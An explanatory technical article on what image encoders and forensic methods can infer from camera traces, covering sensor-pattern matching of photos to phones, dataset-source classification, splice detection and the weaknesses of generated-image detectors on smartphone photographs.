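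The right test depends on the use. A hospital that wants to share embeddings without revealing their source should train several kinds of classifier, including nonlinear ones, to predict the source from the embeddings. For image search, a test like PairCams is more relevant, because it measures whether the camera changes the results. A diagnostic model needs testing on scanners and hospitals it hasn't seen. For a model that estimates distance, hiding the focal length would remove information it needs.

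## What a model can infer from the traces

A trace that separates phones from older cameras may be useless for identifying which phone took a picture. The task gets harder as it narrows from the type of camera to the maker, the model and the individual device, because the remaining candidates have more in common. Two phones of the same model share a lens design, a sensor design and software, and differ only in wear and small manufacturing variations.

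What can be inferred from the traces also depends on the tool. An encoder such as CLIP works from a shrunken copy of the picture, whereas a forensic method can examine the full-size file and compare it with other photographs from a suspected camera.

### Type, make and model

Telling a phone from another kind of camera is the easiest task, because the two differ in lens, sensor and software. The nearest-neighbour tests showed that general encoders pick up some of this difference without special training.

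The camera's maker is harder to infer. Probes on ordinary encoders do better than guessing but are still wrong about most photographs. Networks trained to recognise particular phones can do far better. Jackson and colleagues trained some that were rarely wrong, but these had to distinguish only five phones, each from a different brand, so their higher accuracy reflects an easier test as well as specialised training.

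Camera models from one maker often share its colour tuning, so telling them apart may depend on finer details. Cameras of the same model leave similar demosaicing patterns, and lenses differ between models. In *Learning Lens Blur Fields*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) found considerable differences between the blur of an iPhone 12 Pro and that of an iPhone 14 Pro. Shrinking a full-size photograph to 224 pixels weakens these details.

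### Matching a photograph to one sensor

To identify one phone among several of the same model, forensic analysts can use the sensor pattern K, the grid of small fixed errors described earlier. Matching works as follows:

1. Collect photographs that certainly came from the phone, and estimate K from them.
2. Subtract a denoised copy from the photograph in question. The remainder contains the sensor pattern, random noise and some leftover texture from the scene.
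3. Multiply K by the photograph's brightness, because the pattern is stronger in brighter areas.
4. Line up the two grids pixel by pixel and calculate their correlation.
5. Accept the match if the correlation is well above the values that other phones produce.

A simplified calculation shows how such a faint pattern can identify a phone. Suppose the pattern has a strength of 0.7 brightness levels and everything else in the remainder has a strength of 5. With a perfect estimate of K, the correlation is

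0.7 ÷ √(0.7² + 5²) ≈ 0.14

The wrong phone gives a correlation close to zero. With a million independent pixels, chance typically moves it by only about 1 ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.001. The right phone's correlation is more than a hundred times that.

Real photographs fall well short of this. Analysts may have only a few reference pictures, and neighbouring pixels aren't independent because leftover texture and compression affect them together. In the *PRNU-Bench* tests, standard matching often identified the wrong sensor, even with the larger images.

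A general encoder is poorly suited to this task. Standard preprocessing shrinks the picture, which nearly erases K, and then crops it. The encoder also has no reference pattern for the phone, and its embedding of 768 numbers can't store a grid of 12 million values. Training does little to encourage learning such patterns, since one phone's pattern helps predict very few captions or labels.

### Two phones of the same model

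Lenses also vary from one phone to the next. Lin and colleagues measured how a lens spreads a point of light into a small blurred spot. The spot's shape changes across the frame and with the focus setting, so they trained a small neural network to predict the shape for any position and focus.

The user mounts the phone on a tripod and photographs known patterns on a monitor at several focus settings, which takes less than five minutes. Training then estimates the blur that turns the original patterns into the photographed ones. For an iPhone 12 Pro, training takes about 14 hours and produces a 19-megabyte description of the lens.

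The team compared two iPhone 12 Pros with each other, then two iPhone 14 Pros. They measured the blur of each phone eight times, and for four of those measurements they took the phone off its mount and put it back each time. Repeated measurements of one phone varied by much less than the difference in average blur between the two phones of the same model.

Two phones are enough to show that lenses of the same model can differ measurably, but not that every phone has a unique blur. Lin and colleagues leave open how distinct the differences would be across more devices. They also mention that age and knocks can make a lens depart from its design, so a measurement made today might not match a photograph taken three years ago.

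The method also needs the phone itself, raw sensor data and a known pattern, so it can't yet trace an ordinary photograph. Lin and colleagues suggest recovering the blur from unknown scenes as future work. Even if that works, the blur from a camera with interchangeable lenses would identify the lens, while K identifies the sensor.

### What deleting the EXIF record hides

Deleting the EXIF record does remove the most revealing facts about a photograph. The record can include where and when the photograph was taken, which can lead to someone's home without any analysis of the pixels. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) collected 935,399 smartphone photographs from the web whose records still named the phone, and 41.3% of them had valid GPS coordinates. In the slightly larger collection before filtering, 98.4% of the records included the time of capture.

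But deleting the record leaves the pixels unchanged. Someone who has other photographs from the same phone, perhaps from the owner's public account, can still compare sensor patterns. The same comparison could link two anonymous accounts to one phone without revealing its owner. Posting a much smaller copy makes this harder, because shrinking weakens K. It doesn't hide faces, street signs or the view from a window, or less obvious personal facts such as race, which networks can predict from X-rays.

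A sensor match is most useful when there is already a suspect. Suppose a method wrongly matches a photograph to one in 10,000 phones that didn't take it. If investigators test one innocent person's phone, the risk of a false match is 0.01%. If they search a database of a million phones, they can expect about 100 false matches.

CLIP's embeddings contain hints about the type and make of the camera, but these can't identify a phone's owner, because thousands of people may own the same phone model. LAION-Mobile contains about 636,000 photographs from Apple phones (68.0% of the dataset), including 74,294 from the iPhone 6. Even a vision model that recognised every iPhone 6 perfectly would still be far from identifying one person. A rare camera would narrow the search much more. CLIP might also recognise a famous face or building, but it would do so from the picture's content, not the camera's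 traces.

### Which collection a picture came from

Image collections differ in the size and compression of their pictures as well as in their subjects. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested whether networks can tell which of three collections an image belongs to: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the internet) or DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). A network trained on a million images from each was right 84.7% of the time on new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers, who could look through the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

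The information is also present in embeddings from an encoder not trained for this task. Liu and He used MAE, a self-supervised encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. They trained it on images from the three collections without source labels, froze it, and then trained a linear classifier to predict each image's collection from its embeddings. The classifier reached 78.4% accuracy, and 76.2% with a version of MAE trained only on ImageNet.

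To find out whether low-level traces explained the results, Liu and He altered every image and trained new networks from the altered versions.

| Change to every image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Strong colour changes | 80.2% |
| Strong noise | 75.1% |
| Strong blur | 78.1% |
| Reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 78.4% |
| Reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4% |

The conclusion that the networks used more than low-level traces is probably right, but each test made only one change to the images. A network could still use differences in colour when the images were blurred, and differences in sharpness when the colours were random.

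Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that most of the accuracy comes from image size. The three collections have different mixes of sizes, and resizing every image to 224 × 224 pixels leaves a trace of its original size, since enlarged images look softer than shrunken ones. They also point to another of Liu and He's results: a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, far above the volunteers. Such a small network seems unlikely to understand pictures better than people do.

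Researchers trained three networks to recognise which collection an image came from, with 84% to 87% accuracy, and then showed them computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 × 100 pixels, each network assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp, which has many images of about that size. At 640 × 640 pixels, the networks assigned about half to CC, the most common source of images that size. The networks therefore responded to an image's original size when it offered few other clues. Ordinary pictures also have recognisable content, so this test can't show how much the networks normally rely on size.

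Saleknia and Sabokrou also shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 × 224, which makes the resizing traces more alike. Networks trained on these images scored 68% to 72%, losing about a quarter to a third of their advantage over guessing. Some of that loss could come from missing detail in the objects, and some resizing traces probably remained.

Another of their tests is less convincing. They shrank each image to 224 × 224 pixels, enlarged it to its original size, and subtracted the original. Networks trained on the differences scored 88% to 89%, which they take as a sign that resizing traces are enough. But the differences still contain content, because subtracting a softened copy from a picture leaves the edges and fine texture of its objects.

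Image size alone also doesn't easily explain why more training data helps. In Liu and He's experiments, accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 images per collection to 80.1% with 100,000 and 84.7% with a million. Saleknia and Sabokrou suggest that more images give the network a better estimate of each collection's mix of sizes, but they also show that 2,000 images are enough for a nearly perfect estimate. The gains beyond 10,000 images must have another cause, such as learning to detect size more accurately from the pixels or learning more about the content.

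To measure differences in content, Saleknia and Sabokrou divided DINOv2 embeddings into three groups without using the collection labels. After they matched each group to a collection as well as possible, 47.0% of images were in the group for their own collection. A linear classifier trained on the same embeddings scored 66.9%. Their conclusion that the collections hardly differ in content is too strong, because grouping follows the largest differences between images, perhaps between pictures of people and pictures of products. A smaller difference in content could still help a trained classifier tell the collections apart.

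Other evidence suggests that the collections differ in content. Liu and He's volunteers noticed more people and scenery in YFCC and more white backgrounds in DataComp. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) classified transformed versions of images and identified structure and semantics as key factors in telling the collections apart. Networks trained to recognise the three collections also learned something about objects, since a linear classifier on their embeddings reached 27.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights.

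Both content and traces therefore contribute, and resizing probably accounts for a substantial part of the accuracy. These experiments don't measure exactly how much of Liu and He's 78.4% comes from content and how much from traces. MAE may depend on traces more than DINOv2 does, because it is trained to reconstruct pixels, which favors keeping fine detail.

### Finding where two photographs were joined

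If someone pastes a person from one photograph into another, the two parts may contain traces of different cameras even when the join is invisible. Huh and colleagues used such differences in 2018 to detect spliced images, as Zheng and colleagues describe. Huh's network compared two patches and predicted which EXIF fields had the same value for both. A second classifier used these predictions to decide whether the patches came from the same photograph.

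Zheng and colleagues' encoder doesn't need the second classifier. Its training on EXIF text already gives similar embeddings to patches from cameras with similar properties. To check a picture, their method:

1. cuts overlapping patches from across the picture, with 25 along its longer side;
2. computes an embedding for each patch;
3. measures the similarity of every pair of embeddings;
4. combines the similarities into one score, with a low score suggesting a splice;
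5. groups similar patches and treats the smaller region as the pasted part.

Suppose a picture has 100 patches, 20 of them pasted in from another photograph. Two patches have a similarity of 0.9 if they come from the same photograph and 0.3 if they don't. About 32% of pairs are mixed, so the average similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.71. The actual score gives extra weight to high similarities, but the principle is the same. The method needs neither examples of spliced images nor the EXIF record of the picture it checks.

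In a separate test that did use labelled examples, Zheng and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell real images from manipulated ones. The classifiers used embeddings from different encoders, and the images came from two collections, CASIA I and CASIA II.

| What the encoder learned from | CASIA I, resized | CASIA I, cropped | CASIA II, resized | CASIA II, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIF text | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
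| Unaltered crops of the same photograph | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Captions (CLIP) | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Altered copies of images (MoCo) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet labels | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Training on EXIF text gave the best score in every column, but CLIP was only 0.03 or 0.04 behind. CLIP's sensitivity to image processing may have helped it, but a classifier trained on labelled examples can also learn from content, such as an object that looks out of place.

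Comparing camera traces can miss an edit that combines two photographs taken on the same phone with similar settings, because their traces may agree. It can also miss an object copied within one photograph. False alarms can occur because a phone can treat parts of a single picture differently, for example by blurring the background in software or merging fewer exposures where something moved.

### Detecting generated images

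An image generator has no lens or sensor, so missing or unusual camera traces might reveal that a picture was generated. General encoders proved useful for detecting such pictures. Ojha and colleagues (2023) fed frozen CLIP embeddings to either a linear classifier or a nearest-neighbour search among labelled real and generated images. Their method, later called UnivFD, scored near-perfectly on its original benchmark.

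Stojnić and colleagues suspected that CLIP worked well because its embeddings contain so much information about image processing. To test this, they repeated the nearest-neighbour method with the ResNet-50 networks they had trained on ImageNet, including those trained with JPEG settings tied to categories. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3% across 19 test sets, ranging from 49.5% to 69.1%, where guessing would score 50%. Stojnić and colleagues report that the networks trained with strong correlations between settings and categories, which were more sensitive to traces, did noticeably better.

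The comparison keeps the network design and training photographs the same, so it supports the idea that sensitivity to traces helps detect generated images. But it starts from a very weak detector, and it doesn't test CLIP. The more sensitive networks had also learned to recognise JPEG settings, which alone could have raised their scores if the real and generated test images were compressed differently.

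This is a common danger in tests of generated-image detectors. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 photographs saved as JPEG files and 1,000 generated images saved as PNG files, a format that discards nothing. A detector can score 100% by looking for the edges of JPEG's 8 × 8 blocks. If someone then posts the generated images on a website that converts them to JPEG, the detector labels them all as photographs and its accuracy falls to 50%. Grommelt and colleagues (2024) examined this bias in *Fake or JPEG?*

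Developers can reduce the problem by giving real and generated images the same range of sizes and compression settings. Saving every file once more at the same quality isn't enough, because the photographs would then have been compressed twice and the generated images only once, and double compression leaves its own traces.

### Learning only from photographs

A detector can avoid learning differences between real and generated training files if it learns only from photographs. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained such a network to predict 14 EXIF fields, including the camera's make and model, ISO and focal length. For fields with categories, such as make, the network chooses among the common values. For numerical fields, it compares two photographs and predicts which has the higher value:

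probability that A is higher = Φ((score of A − score of B) ÷ √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the network gives photograph A a focal-length score of 2 and photograph B a score of 1, the probability that A has the longer focal length is 76%. Comparing photographs this way works even when the recorded values are unevenly spaced.

To keep the network from relying on content, Zhong and colleagues cut each picture into patches, discarded their positions and applied filters that remove everything except fine detail. The resulting embedding has 528 numbers. They modelled the distribution of these embeddings for ordinary photographs, and the detector flags an image as generated if its embedding is very unlikely under that model.

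Zhong and colleagues report that this approach works well across many generators and after mild processing. They trained a second version with images from ProGAN, an older generator, as examples of generated pictures.

The version trained only on photographs can't learn to associate PNG files with generated images, because it has no generated training images. A difference in file format could still inflate its test score if the format makes the generated images look unusual. This version also treats any image unlike its training photographs as suspicious, which could include a scan of an old print, a heavily filtered picture or a photograph from a new phone.

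### Twelve detectors on smartphone photographs

von Stryk and Keuper built LAION-Mobile to measure how often detectors mistake real phone photographs for generated images. They tested 12 detectors on 9,115 of the photographs (738 for one slow detector). They also used NTIRE 2026, a recent benchmark of real and generated images. Zhong and colleagues' detector was not among the 12.

A detector gives each image a score, and its user has to choose a threshold above which an image counts as generated. Von Stryk and Keuper chose the threshold at which the detector has the same error rate on real images as on generated ones. They did this once with images from ProGAN and once with images from NTIRE. The table shows five of the detectors.

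| Detector | AUC in its own paper | AUC on NTIRE | Phone photos flagged, ProGAN threshold | Phone photos flagged, NTIRE threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGID-DINOv3 | – | 0.624 | 97.7% | 63.3% |
| UnivFD | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| IAPL | 1.000 | 0.505 | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| CNNDetection | 1.000 | 0.471 | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 1.000 | 0.457 | 3.6% | 91.3% |

No detector had an AUC above 0.624 on NTIRE, and five did significantly worse than guessing. With the older threshold, UnivFD flags only 0.2% of phone photographs, but it also misses almost all of NTIRE's generated images.

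The paper describes phone photographs as harder for detectors than the NTIRE images, which fits the results for IAPL and Effort but not those for UnivFD. If UnivFD's scores for real and generated images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.600 means that the NTIRE threshold flags about 43% of NTIRE's real images, compared with 39.1% of the phone photographs. On the same assumption, IAPL and Effort would flag only about half of NTIRE's real images, but they flagged around 90% of the phone photographs.

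An earlier paper by Keuper and Keuper predicted that phones with more neural-network processing would cause more false alarms. Only two of the 12 detectors followed this pattern. Four showed the opposite, and the other six showed no clear difference. Some detectors that rely on fine detail gave lower scores to photos from newer phones, perhaps because those phones remove noise that the detectors mistake for a sign that an image was generated.

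The prediction could still hold for current phones. Of the photographs with a known phone release date, only 212 (0.03%) came from phones released in 2021 or later, so the collection has very few pictures from phones that might add generated texture, the kind of processing that Masud and colleagues warn about.

Such phones also make it harder to say what a detector should look for. Von Stryk and Keuper count a photograph of a physical scene as real whatever the phone's software did to it. Masud and colleagues would instead let viewers recover an estimate of the picture as it was before the generative step. When a photo is taken, the phone would train a small neural network to undo that step. It would save this network in the image file's metadata, along with a second network that the first one needs, using about 180 kilobytes. Someone who removed all the metadata for privacy would therefore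 also remove the means of recovering the earlier picture.
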